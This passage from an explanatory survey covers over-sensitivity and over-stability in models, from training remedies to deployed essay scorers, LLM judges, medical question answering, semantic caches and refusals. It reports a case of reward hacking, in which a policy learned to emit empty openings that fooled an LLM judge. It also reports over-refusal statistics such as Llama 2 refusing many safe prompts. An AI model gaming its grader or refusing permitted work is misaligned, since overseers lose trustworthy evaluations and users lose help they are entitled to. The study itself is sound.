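Niu and Bansal did not train one system on both kinds of edit. Their combined run used only Should-Not-Change edits, and they did not report how the resulting system handled negations. The study offers a remedy for each failure but doesn't show whether the remedies work together.

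Niu and Bansal also found a case where training against over-stability would do harm. In another task, two programs with private lists chat to find the one entry that both lists contain. An edit replaced the names in one program's messages with names from the other's list that were not part of the shared entry. The program receiving such a message can't distinguish a misleading name from a helpful one. Training it to respond differently would teach it to ignore names that it needs, so they left this edit out of training. A meaning-changing edit is useful for training only if the model can detect the change from its input.

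Niu and Bansal made VHRED less sensitive to grammar errors by changing its vocabulary, without altering the training data. They split rare words into pieces, so that "cakes" could become "cake" and "s". Grammar errors then lowered VHRED's score only from 5.99 to 5.86, which was not a significant drop.

### Balanced Adversarial Training

Chen and colleagues combined the two signals in one loss. For each training input x, a program creates a version x_f with synonyms and a version x_o with an antonym. The model turns each version into a list of numbers, called its representation, and d measures the distance between two representations. In the triplet version of the method, the loss is

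L = −log f(y|x) + λ max(0, d(x, x_f) + m − d(x, x_o)),

where f(y|x) is the probability of the correct label. The first term is the usual loss for the original input. The second pulls the synonym version towards the original and pushes the antonym version away, until the antonym version is farther away by at least the margin m. The constant λ sets how much this term counts.

For example, with m = 1 and distances of 0.2 for the synonym version and 0.3 for the antonym version, the second term is 0.9. If training changes the distances to 0.1 and 0.8, the term falls to 0.3. The method directly addresses distance-oracle misalignment by training the model to place a paraphrase closer than an opposite. Like the max-margin loss, it doesn't require the correct label for the antonym version.

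The table compares three ways of training BERT for natural language inference. SAFER is the synonym-only method that made models more over-stable.

| Training | Accuracy | Success of antonym attack | Success of synonym attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84% | 57% | 37% |
| SAFER | 84% | 63% | 11% |
| Balanced, triplet version | 85% | 34% | 26% |

Balanced training reduced both failures compared with normal training, without lowering accuracy. But it reduced successful synonym attacks only about 40% as much as SAFER did. On duplicate questions, it cut the success rate of antonym attacks on BERT from 45% to 16%, and of synonym attacks from 21% to 16%.

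Some of the trade-off remains within the method. Chen and colleagues also tested a pairwise version with separate weights for synonym and antonym edits. Increasing the synonym weight made antonym attacks more successful, and increasing the antonym weight made synonym attacks slightly more successful. Users still have to decide which error matters more.

The attacks used the same lists of synonyms and antonyms as the training, so the experiment did not test the model on a changed attack, as Jia and Liang did by moving their decoys. Chen and colleagues tested SAFER, but not their own method, on negations. It is therefore unclear whether balanced training helps a model detect opposites in general or mainly the kind of antonym swap used in training.

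### A loss that penalises unused evidence

These methods all require someone to choose the training edits in advance. Jacobsen and colleagues instead changed the loss so that a network could not leave useful evidence out of its class scores. They used their invertible network, which outputs class scores z_s and an unused remainder z_n.

They added a second classifier, the nuisance classifier, which tries to predict the label from the remainder. If p(y|z_s) is the probability of the correct label according to the class scores, and q(y|z_n) is its probability according to the nuisance classifier, the independence cross-entropy loss for one image is

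−log p(y|z_s) + log q(y|z_n).

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. Training adjusts the nuisance classifier's weights to increase the second term and the main network's weights to reduce the whole sum. The main network therefore has to give the correct label a high score and remove any information about the label from the remainder.

In the earlier example of the 3s marked with a white dot, the scores reflected only the dot, and the digit's shape stayed in the remainder. The nuisance classifier can recognise that shape, so the new loss penalises the network. An invertible network preserves everything in the picture, so it can't discard the shape and can reduce the penalty only by moving the information about the label into the scores. This argument would fail for an ordinary network, which could discard the shape.

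In practice, Jacobsen and colleagues added another term that makes training more stable and encourages the scores and the remainder to be independent. They then repeated their experiment of combining one image's scores with another's remainder. After ordinary training, they could turn almost any digit into any other without changing the scores. After training with the new loss, the same procedure changed a digit's style but not which digit it was. They showed this with sample images and did not report an over-stability rate.

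The table shows error rates on the digits with planted clues after the informative pixel was removed or the background textures were shuffled.

| Network and loss | Pixel removed | Textures shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, new loss | 34.7% | 60.0% |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 38% for the new loss is measured against the ResNet, so part of it comes from using a different network. Comparing the two invertible networks is fairer, and there errors fell by 22 and 14 percentage points.

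The errors that occur when the pixel is removed are a form of over-sensitivity, and the recombined images test for over-stability. The method therefore reduced both failures, although the main experiments did not include a search for adversarial noise.

Many errors remain. Jacobsen and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the scores keep all the information about the label even after a clue disappears. One assumption is that training has removed all information about the label from the remainder, which is hard to confirm because a weak nuisance classifier might miss some of it. Even if the scores contain the information, the highest score might not belong to the right digit.

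### Training a model to say "no answer"

In reading comprehension, a question can still have a correct training target after an edit changes its meaning. If a question with a swapped name has no answer in the passage, the target is "no answer". Welbl and colleagues used such questions in two defences. Data augmentation adds questions with randomly swapped names to the training data, while adversarial training searches for swaps that mislead the current model. The table shows results for BERT on SQuAD2.0, using their largest search to attack each model.

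| Training | Questions attacked successfully | F1, answerable questions | Accuracy, unanswerable questions | F1, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 54.7% | 77.1 | 76.0% | 76.5 |
| Data augmentation | 18.9% | 72.2 | 80.7% | 76.5 |
| Adversarial training | 28.3% | 76.4 | 77.1% | 76.7 |

Random swaps worked better than searched ones, although they take less computation to produce. Welbl and colleagues suspected that the adversarially trained model had overfit to the swaps the search found.

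After data augmentation, the model lost 4.9 points on answerable questions but did better on unanswerable ones, so the overall F1 score does not reveal the loss. This could happen if the model had become more likely to say "no answer." Such a model might also decline to answer a harmless paraphrase of a question it could answer before, which would be over-sensitivity, but Welbl and colleagues did not test paraphrases.

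To check for the kind of overfitting that undermined the AddSent retraining, they attacked the models with names that did not appear in the training swaps. The success rates were 51.7% for normal training, 20.7% for data augmentation and 23.8% for adversarial training. The benefit of both defences therefore extended beyond the names used in training.

Data augmentation also raised BERT's F1 on AddSent from 66.0 to 70.3, although the added training questions came with no decoy sentences. By the paper's classification of the decoys, this is also a modest gain against over-sensitivity.

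The largest gain came when each training paragraph contained only one possible answer of the right type. On paragraphs with several candidates, data augmentation raised F1 by 10.9 points for questions about numbers (from 48.0 to 58.9), 7.4 for dates and 3.5 for people. Training on questions with swapped names makes the model less likely to pick the only number in a paragraph automatically, because that number is now the wrong answer. But BERT scored 80.5 on numbers after training on mixed paragraphs, so the altered questions recovered only about a third of the F1 lost by training on the biased data.

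### Counterfactually augmented data

A program can swap names, but it can't easily rewrite a whole review to express the opposite opinion. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) gave human workers film reviews and natural language inference examples, each with a new label, and asked them to revise the text to fit the label without making unnecessary changes.

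Suppose one review calls a horror film gripping and the revised version calls it dull. Both contain the word "horror", so a model trained on the pair can't use that word to predict the label, but it can use "gripping" and "dull". The shared words thus discourage over-sensitivity to irrelevant details, and the changed words discourage over-stability.

Kaushik and colleagues found that classifiers trained only on the original texts did poorly on the revised ones, and vice versa. Classifiers trained on both sets did well on both and relied less on irrelevant clues such as a film's genre. However, the revised test texts came from the same kind of editing as the revised training texts, so success on them doesn't show that a model will handle other changes.

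Later studies found that training on counterfactually augmented data often doesn't improve generalisation. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) compared augmented and ordinary training sets of similar size for natural language inference. Models trained on the augmented data did not generalise better, and they were sometimes less robust on difficult examples. Because revising a text takes human effort, augmented data should be compared with an equal amount of new data.

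Joshi and He (2022), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, traced the problem to a lack of variety in the edits. The words that workers change affect the label, but a model may learn to rely on them and ignore other evidence that nobody edited. The edits can also strengthen a misleading pattern. For example, if workers usually created contradictions by adding "not", a model could learn to treat any sentence with "not" as a contradiction.

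### Consistency training for large language models

Most training scores each of a language model's answers separately, by comparing it with a target or giving it a reward. Pres and colleagues point out that we can't define consistency this way, because it is a relation between answers. They propose a function φ that takes two or more inputs and the model's answers to them. For two wordings of a question, φ might be 0 if the answers agree and −1 if they don't. One way to use it is to add it to the ordinary loss L(θ), for example by minimising

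L(θ) − λ · (average of φ),

where λ sets the importance of agreement. Without the ordinary loss, a model could collapse into giving one answer to everything, as MedGemma-4B did.

*RoParQ* trains the model to make the comparison in its written reasoning. Each training example contains a multiple-choice question and a paraphrase of it. The instructions tell the model to restate the question, write its own paraphrase and check that it would choose the same option for both. This teaches the model to look for agreement between wordings, but gives it no practice in noticing when two similar questions require different options. The study's consistency score wouldn't detect this weakness.

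*Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) doesn't need correct answers for training. The model answers the same question under several prompt wordings, and the most common answer becomes the training target. Training then makes the model's outputs for the other wordings more like its outputs for those where it confidently gave the majority answer. Across 11 datasets, the method increased agreement, raised the average F1 and reduced the variation between formats, including formats not used in training.

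If the majority answer is wrong, training makes the error more consistent. The rise in average F1 suggests that this harm didn't outweigh the benefits on these datasets. But agreement and variation between formats measure only over-sensitivity, and a higher F1 on ordinary questions doesn't show that the model would notice a small change in meaning.

#### Searching for difficult paraphrases

*Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to write paraphrases that make other models fail. At first, the model earned a reward for keeping a question's meaning and producing varied wordings. Later, it earned a reward only if a second model, which had answered the original question correctly, answered the paraphrase incorrectly. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, judged whether the meaning had stayed the same, and a paraphrase that failed this check earned no reward.

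They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on the resulting paraphrases. The training questions came from SimpleQuestions, a collection of short factual questions. For the test, four different models each wrote eight paraphrases of every question, and the researchers kept those that passed the meaning check. The table shows results on SimpleQuestions before and after fine-tuning.

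| Writer of the test paraphrases | Average accuracy | Questions right in every wording | Questions right in at least one wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination-R1 | 21.2% → 26.4% | 6.1% → 16.9% | 38.3% → 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.6% → 26.3% | 5.7% → 18.3% | 42.0% → 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.2% → 26.7% | 6.3% → 18.7% | 41.2% → 35.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.5% → 27.4% | 10.8% → 19.1% | 40.8% → 35.9% |

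Fine-tuning raised the share of questions that the model got right in every wording, and the gain was similar whichever model wrote the paraphrases. The model therefore did not just learn the style of one writer. The share also rose on PopQA, another factual test, from 3.8% to 8.1% with Hallucination-R1's paraphrases. These results are better evidence against the objection to Jia and Liang's retraining than most such studies provide.

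The last column shows that the share of questions the model got wrong in every wording rose from 61.7% to 64.6% with Hallucination-R1's paraphrases. So some of the added consistency is in wrong answers. Yu and colleagues' explanation is that fine-tuning helps the model give stable answers to questions it can already answer but adds little new knowledge.

Their main experiments measured only over-sensitivity. A model could become more consistent by relying more on the name in a question and less on the rest of the question. It would then give the same answer to every paraphrase of "Where was she born?", but might also give that answer to "Where did she die?". The rise in average accuracy suggests that the model was not simply ignoring the rest of the question, but testing this directly would require pairs of questions like these.

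The meaning check is another possible weakness. The paraphrase writer was trained to cause wrong answers with paraphrases that pass DeepSeek-V3's check, which rewards any change of meaning that the check misses. Training on such a paraphrase would teach the model to keep its answer when it should change it, which is over-stability. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that errors by the judge may affect their results, and they describe the fine-tuning study as preliminary.

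### Pairs with different answers

The function φ could also penalise a model for giving the same answer to two similar questions that need different answers. A developer could combine paraphrases with altered riddles, reversed instructions or questions about a different person, and supply the correct answer to each. This would apply the idea behind Balanced Adversarial Training to models that write their answers.

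*Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (2024) did something similar with a language model's internal representations. It brought the representations of equivalent instructions and their inputs closer together and pushed those with different meanings apart. The model's accuracy on instructions with varied wording rose by 2.5% on average. This result concerns over-sensitivity, although the training also included examples with different meanings.

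There is much less evidence on how such pairs affect over-stability in the large models of 2025 and 2026. The clearest measurements still come from BERT and RoBERTa. Newer models may respond differently, since some of their over-stability seems to come from memorized problems and their solutions.

### Voting over rephrasings

Users who can't retrain a model can ask it the same question in several ways and take the most common answer. *Paraphrase and Solve* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that voting across rewordings of mathematics problems gave better results than voting across repeated answers to one wording. The study measured accuracy and sensitivity to wording, so it provides little evidence about over-stability.

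Voting helps only if the model's most common answer is the right one. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and a model gives the right one with 80% probability for each wording, independently of the others. A vote over five wordings is then right 94% of the time. If the probability is only 30%, the vote is right 16% of the time.

The second case could easily arise with an altered riddle. If the model fails to account for the changed condition in most wordings, voting makes the familiar wrong answer more likely to win. The program that rewrites the riddle could make this worse by restoring the usual condition, which would remove the change before the riddle reaches the model. Voting can therefore increase over-stability even as it makes answers more consistent across wordings.

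The benefit may be small even for ordinary factual questions. When Faghih and colleagues judged GPT-4.1 by its most common verdict across paraphrases, its accuracy on SimpleQA hardly changed. They used the most common verdict rather than the most common answer, but the result suggests that rewording alone helps a model little with facts it doesn't reliably know.

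## What the failures do in deployed language systems

Most of the tests described so far treat over-sensitivity and over-stability as equally bad. In deployed systems, the two failures usually cause different harms and affect different people. This is true of systems that mark essays, answer medical questions, reuse stored answers or refuse harmful requests. Nearly all the measurements come from laboratory tests, and the few reports of trouble in use are complaints and anecdotes.

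### Automated grading

For a model that marks student essays, an edit preserves the meaning if a trained marker would give the edited essay the same mark. Both failures are matters of degree, since an over-sensitive model changes the mark too much and an over-stable one changes it too little. Over-stability lets weak essays score as well as good ones, which harms other candidates and the institutions that rely on the marks. Over-sensitivity can lower a student's mark because of an unlucky choice of words.

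Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, tested three neural scorers on high-school students' answers to eight exam questions. SkipFlow and MANN were leading research systems, and the researchers built the third on BERT. They used integrated gradients to estimate how much each word contributed to the mark:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

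Here F is the scorer, x is the essay and b is an empty essay, which should get a mark of zero. The method turns the empty essay into the real one in small steps, as α rises from 0 to 1, and sums how strongly the mark responds to word i at each step. The contributions of all the words add up to the mark.

The researchers then edited the essays in ways that should have lowered the mark.

| Edit | Effect on the mark |
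|---|---|
| Delete the 40% of words that contribute least | Less than 1% (MANN) |
| Put the sentences in random order | 10% (SkipFlow), 2% (MANN), 3% (BERT) |
| Replace the most and least important words with similar ones | 9.8% (SkipFlow), 2.4% (MANN), 3% (BERT) |
| Add a false statement at the start (one example, marked out of 30) | 24 → 25 (SkipFlow), 18 → 18 (MANN), 21 → 22 (BERT) |

When shuffling the sentences changed a mark, it raised the mark about half the time. In another example, the researchers kept only the most important 40% of an essay's words and put them in random order. The three scorers gave these shuffled words 26, 15 and 5 out of 30, and the original essay 25, 16 and 4.

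The paper tested for over-sensitivity by searching for short phrases that would change the mark of any essay. Adding "loyalty gratitude friendship" raised every mark that SkipFlow gave on one question, by half the scale on average. Adding "grandkids auditory auditory" lowered 97% of its marks on another question, by 0.3 of the scale on average. According to the paper's summary, adding a few words changes the mark of about 95% of essays, but the detailed results vary much more: across five questions and the three scorers, three-word phrases raised the marks of 41–100% of essays, and phrases chosen to lower marks did so for 14–81%.

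Two experienced markers compared the originals with 50 edited essays of each kind. They agreed that the mark should fall for all the over-stability edits except word replacements, where they said so in 78% of cases. For the added phrases, they recommended a small reduction, so raising the mark by half the scale is a serious error.

Singla and colleagues traced both failures to a reliance on individual words. The scorers largely ignored word order, so shuffling an essay's words hardly changed its mark. They had also learned which words tended to appear in essays with a particular mark. "Homesickness", for instance, was associated with the top mark on one question. Such words are misleading clues, like the white dot in the digit experiment.

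The study tested research models on a public dataset, so it doesn't show how often commercial scorers make these mistakes. The paper's evidence from actual use is weaker. It cites press reports that Utah's automatic scorer gave students lower marks for using keywords relevant to the question and higher marks for unrelated content. It also cites Ohio as a state where schools used automatic scoring without human markers, which would leave nobody to notice such errors.

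The researchers also trained a second program to flag suspicious essays for a human marker. It recognised the added phrases with 94.3% accuracy, including phrases it had not seen in training. But the same search had produced all the phrases, so the result may not hold for other tricks.

#### Language models as graders

Developers now use language models to mark other models' answers, and these judges can be over-sensitive or over-stable. A judge is over-sensitive if its verdict depends on something irrelevant, such as which of two answers comes first. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare pairs of answers in both orders, and it gave the same verdict in only about two-thirds of cases. *JudgeSense* tests for over-sensitivity to the wording of the judge's instructions instead.

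Over-stability is easier to see when the judge has a reference answer to compare with. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues replaced whole answers with a colon or an opening such as "Let's solve this problem step by step". Several widely used models often marked these empty answers as correct. The researchers had noticed the problem when a model being trained on rewards from a judge began to produce little except such openings. They made a judge more reliable by training it on truncated answers labelled as wrong, which are again edits that change the correct output.

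A judge that accepts an answer that no longer fits the question can also hide over-stability in the model it is marking.

### Medical questions

In medicine, a paraphrase is safe if both wordings must have the same answer for every patient. "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?" qualify because a pneumothorax is a collapsed lung. If an over-sensitive model answers "no" to one and "yes" to the other, a doctor who asks both will notice the conflict. Over-stability is harder to notice, since a model that ignores the X-ray can give the same confident answer every time. Most of the harm from either failure falls on the patient.

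*PSF-Med* contains 26,850 questions about chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, with 92,856 paraphrases. GPT-5-mini kept a paraphrase only if it judged that the paraphrase and the original question would have the same yes-or-no answer for every possible chest X-ray. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with GPT-5-mini on 458 of 500 pairs. There was no formal review by doctors, so some of the changed answers may be correct responses to a paraphrase that changed the question's meaning.

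On the American X-rays, the share of answers that changed when the question was paraphrased ranged from 3.3% to 36.8%. The lowest figure came from a version of MedGemma-4B that the researchers had fine-tuned throughout, but that version answered only 40.0% of the Spanish questions correctly. A version in which they had fine-tuned just five layers changed 4.2% of its answers on the American X-rays and answered 82.1% of the Spanish questions correctly.

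The paper is unclear about what these percentages measure. The text describes them as the share of questions for which at least one paraphrase changes the answer, but the caption of the main table describes a rate per paraphrase. The first figure is usually higher, because one changed answer is enough to count a question.

Small changes in how a question was framed had the largest effect. Edits such as changing "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?" altered 25–35% of answers, while swapping in a synonym altered 6–8%.

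#### Is a steady model looking at the X-ray?

The researchers also replaced the X-ray with a blank image or with one from a different patient.

| Model | Answer changed by a paraphrase | Same answer with a blank image | Answer changed by another patient's X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4% | 85.0% | 19.6% |
| MedGemma-4B | 18.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 71.2% | 26.4% |

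MedGemma-27B was the most consistent of the three models under paraphrase, but it also gave the same answer to about four in five questions when it was given the wrong patient's X-ray. Its answers changed for the other fifth, so it makes some use of the image. The table doesn't show how often the correct answer differed between the two patients, so we can't tell whether the model's answers should have changed more often.

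Suppose that 10% of X-rays show a certain finding. The correct answer about that finding then differs between two randomly chosen patients in 18% of cases (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), so a change rate of 19.6% would be about right. But if half of the original X-rays in the test show the finding, the correct answer differs in 50% of cases (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1), and 19.6% would be far too low. Testing with pairs of X-rays known to require different answers would remove this uncertainty.

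CheXagent's answers changed slightly more often when the question was reworded than when the X-ray was replaced with another patient's. This comparison may make the model look worse than it is, because each question had several paraphrases that could change the answer but only one replacement X-ray.

The figures for the two MedGemma models also conflict with the paper's main results, where MedGemma-4B is the steadier model on the same American collection. It changed 6.7% of its answers, compared with 10.6% for MedGemma-27B. The paper says the figures in the table above cover only questions about whether a finding is present, but it gives the number of such questions as 2,499 in one place and 956 in another. It is plausible that steadier models rely less on the image, but this comparison of three models is weak evidence for it.

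Another of the paper's experiments reduced over-sensitivity without making the model ignore the image. The researchers found a feature inside MedGemma-4B that responded strongly to formal wording, such as "Is there radiographic evidence of cardiomegaly?", and weakly to "Big heart?". Switching the feature off reduced the share of changed answers from 15.6% to 10.8% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. The model also responded to another patient's X-ray slightly more often, in 32.4% of cases, up from 30.8%.

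#### A familiar case with a different diagnosis

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests for over-stability with written descriptions of patients. It is named after the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution prevents someone from finding the right one. The test has 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. To build each pair, the researchers chose a patient with two almost equally likely diagnoses and had a language model replace the evidence for the correct one with evidence for the other, leaving the rest of the description largely unchanged.

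Their main measure, the Bias Trap Rate, is the over-stability rate among pairs whose original case the model diagnosed correctly. Suppose a model correctly diagnoses 80 of 100 original cases. On the altered versions of those 80, it gives the old diagnosis for 40, the correct new one for 30 and some other disease for 10. Its Bias Trap Rate is 40/80, or 50%, and it gets both versions right in 30% of all pairs.

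The researchers tested 17 systems and reported that leading models were highly accurate on the original cases but had severe Bias Trap Rates. They also sorted GPT-5's errors by cause. It overlooked the decisive evidence in just over 35% of them, analysed it too little in 43%, and argued it away in 22%. The researchers describe the last two figures as covering only the cases where the model mentioned the evidence, but the three add up to 100%, so they are probably shares of all errors. If so, GPT-5 mentioned the decisive evidence in nearly two-thirds of its errors. This resembles the vision model's failure to use the extra leg recorded in its internal values.

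Four doctors checked 1,500 pairs and judged 96.1% valid, so the altered cases seem reasonably sound. But choosing nearly tied diagnoses makes the test harder than ordinary practice, so its error rates do not estimate how often a model would misdiagnose patients in a clinic. Neither this study nor *PSF-Med* measures harm to patients.

### Stored answers

A service can save time and money by reusing stored answers from a semantic cache. When a question arrives, the cache turns it into an embedding and finds the stored question whose embedding is most similar. It usually measures cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. If the score exceeds a threshold, the service returns the stored answer without running the language model. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) lists Amazon's Bedrock, Microsoft Azure and Alibaba's Higress among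 the platforms with such caches.

Here, two questions have the same meaning if one answer is correct and complete for both. A cache that reuses an answer for a different question makes the whole service over-stable, even if the language model behind it would have distinguished the two questions. If the cache fails to recognise a paraphrase, the service generates a new answer, which costs the operator money and adds delay. A wrongly reused answer harms the user instead. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) therefore describes a cache that tolerates missed paraphrases but not wrong reuse.

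#### Why a threshold can fail

Consider an invented example. A pharmacy's chatbot has stored its answer to "Which painkillers can I take with this medicine?" Two more questions arrive:

- "What can I use for a headache while I'm on these tablets?" is a paraphrase for this purpose and scores 0.86.
- "Which painkillers can I not take with this medicine?" needs the opposite list and scores 0.93.

| Threshold | Paraphrase (0.86) | Negated question (0.93) |
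|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | Correctly reuses the answer | Wrongly reuses the answer |
| 0.90 | Generates a new answer | Wrongly reuses the answer |
| 0.95 | Generates a new answer | Generates a new answer |

No threshold accepts the paraphrase and rejects the negated question. Zhang and colleagues state the general rule that if a question that needs a different answer scores at least as high as one that needs the same answer, any threshold that accepts the correct match also accepts the wrong one. This is the same distance-oracle misalignment that occurs with pixels, but here the distance is measured between embeddings.

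Real questions produce similar scores. Slides for *Verified Semantic Prompt Caching* (Schroeder, Desai and colleagues) report a score above 0.92 for requests to explain "Round Robin" and "Shortest Job First", two methods of scheduling computer tasks. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (Cui, Ma and Tang, 2026) reports a score of only 0.890 for "best workout plan for weight loss" and "best workout routine to lose weight", although a human reviewer judged that one answer would do for both. The two studies may have used different embedding models, so these scores don't prove that either cache would fail in this way.

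*Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* tests for both failures with 54 paraphrases and 146 questions that need a different answer, including 30 negations and 62 with a different detail, such as another region. All 146 scored above the cache's similarity threshold, and 7 of the paraphrases (13%) fell below it. A cache that relied only on this threshold would have reused a wrong answer for all 146 questions and failed to reuse the right one for those 7 paraphrases. Adding checks on the details of each question eliminated the wrong reuse. The researchers chose difficult questions, so these rates are a poor guide to how often the failures occur in ordinary traffic.

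#### How often caches reuse the wrong answer

Cui and colleagues measured wrong reuse on five streams of questions and prompts, including a large collection of real web searches. The middle column shows the highest share of all queries that received a wrong stored answer in any run on any stream. The last column shows how much each threshold saved on the web searches.

| Similarity threshold | Wrong reuse, worst case | Web searches answered from the cache |
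|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 5.2% | 23.2% |
| 0.98 | 4.0% | 17.0% |
| 0.99 | 2.6% | 8.6% |

Raising the threshold from 0.97 to 0.99 halved the worst error rate but lost almost two-thirds of the savings on web searches. The error rates are also higher if we count only reused answers. At a threshold of 0.97, the cache answered at most about 66% of the queries on any stream, so in the worst case at least 8% of its answers were wrong.

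*GPT Semantic Cache* (2024) reports better results. With a similarity threshold of only 0.8, its cache answered up to 68.8% of queries, and more than 97% of those answers were correct. Even so, up to about 2% of all queries would get a wrong stored answer. The right threshold depends on the embedding model and on how many similar but different questions arrive. Users asking about industrial equipment often change only the machine or the time period, and *Evaluating Temporal Semantic Caching and Workflow Optimization in Agentic Plan-Execute Pipelines* (2026) found that different questions in this setting could have similarity scores above 0.95.

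Not all wrong answers come from confusing two questions. In *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Shah (2026) tested a simple cache in a system that answers questions from a set of documents.

| Questions | Answered from the cache | Wrong stored answer, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeats | 41% | 15.5% |
| Paraphrases | 40% | 22.0% |
| Similar questions about different documents | 62% | 0% |
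| Repeats after the documents had changed | 62% | 35.0% |

An exact repeat of a question has the same correct answer as the original, so most of the errors in the first row probably come from the language model. The cache stores these errors and repeats them to later users. The third row is hard to interpret because the test was meant to contain questions that the cache should reject, yet the cache answered 62% of them and none of those answers counted as wrong.

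The last row shows another kind of over-stability. The question is the same, but its correct answer has changed because the documents contain new numbers. Comparing questions can't detect that change. Conversations cause a similar problem, since the "it" in "How much does it cost?" can refer to different things at different points. In tests based on conversations, 26.0–51.5% of questions received a wrong stored answer.

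Shah added checks that the documents had not changed and that they contained most of the words in the stored answer. Wrong reuse fell to zero on all the tests in the table, but mainly because the cache then answered at most 4% of the questions.

#### Learning when reuse is safe

Cui and colleagues propose Surplus, a cache designed to keep wrongly reused answers below a chosen share of all queries. Whenever the service has to call the language model anyway, Surplus checks whether the stored answer would have been right. It pools these results across paraphrases, ranks queries by estimated risk, and reuses answers for the safest ones until the expected errors approach the limit.

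It also sends a random share φ of the queries it would have answered from the cache to the language model. If A of these checks find a wrong stored answer, the estimated number of wrong answers that reached users is

A(1 − φ)/φ.

With φ = 5% and three wrong answers found, the estimate is 3 × 0.95/0.05 = 57. If the estimate gets too high, Surplus becomes more cautious.

Surplus kept errors within limits of 0.5%, 1% and 2% on all five streams. With a 1% limit, it answered 6.9% of web searches from the cache, twice as many as vCache, an earlier method that also limits errors. But the limit is only as reliable as the check that decides whether a stored answer is right. On web searches, human reviewers were stricter than the benchmark's labels. On a stream of chatbot prompts, replacing the judge Qwen3-8B with Qwen3.8-27B, which accepted fewer stored answers, meant that both Surplus and vCache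 reused only 44–62% as many answers as before.

Another approach is to store a method of answering instead of the answer. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) describes a cache that writes small programs to fill in details such as an item's name and price. When only such details varied, the cache handled over 97% of requests, and about 2% of its answers were wrong. When the verbs varied too, it handled 84% and made more mistakes.

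Here too, there is little evidence of trouble in actual use. The slides by Schroeder and colleagues, which promote vCache, quote a researcher at an international car-sharing company who could not deploy a cache because it wrongly reused responses too often and too unpredictably. No customers were affected, since the cache was not deployed.

### Refusals

The service's policy determines whether a model should help with a request or refuse it, so two companies can correctly treat the same request differently. A needless refusal harms the person who asked, while help with a dangerous request may harm people who have never used the service. A company may therefore accept some needless refusals, but a model that refuses too often is of little use.

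Röttger and colleagues published XSTest in 2023 to test for both errors. It has 250 safe prompts of ten types, many with words that would sound dangerous in another context. One is a question about how to kill a Python process, which means to stop a running program. For contrast, another 200 prompts use similar words in requests that most services should refuse.

Like the misread digit, a needless refusal can be either failure, depending on the reference input. Suppose a model explains how to "stop" a program but refuses when the user writes "kill". If the reference is the "stop" request, the model is over-sensitive, because the two requests mean the same thing. If the reference is a request about killing a person, which the model rightly refuses, the same refusal is over-stable, because the model still refuses after the request has become harmless. A model that explains how to kill a program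 and also how to kill a person is over-stable too, with the harmless request as the reference.

In early results, Meta's Llama 2 with its standard instructions refused 38% of the safe prompts outright and partly refused another 21.6%. Röttger and colleagues attributed these refusals mainly to the model's reliance on particular words. The share of safe prompts a model refuses means little unless we also know the share of unsafe prompts it answers.

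*FalseReject* (2025) tested 29 language models on harmless requests that seem dangerous and found that needless refusals persisted. Fine-tuning on its training data, which pairs such requests with answers that explain the context, reduced these refusals without a general loss of safety. These results predate the leading models of late 2026. XSTest has also been public since 2023, so newer models may score well partly because they have already seen its prompts.

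Some developers have also moved away from a choice between answering and refusing. In 2025, OpenAI described a method called safe completions, which it used for GPT-5. Training rewards a response for being as helpful as possible within the safety rules, so the model can give general information and leave out dangerous details. This makes paired tests harder to score. A model might give the same cautious, general answer to a harmless request and its dangerous counterpart. It would have refused neither, but the user who made the harmless request would not get details that were safe to give.
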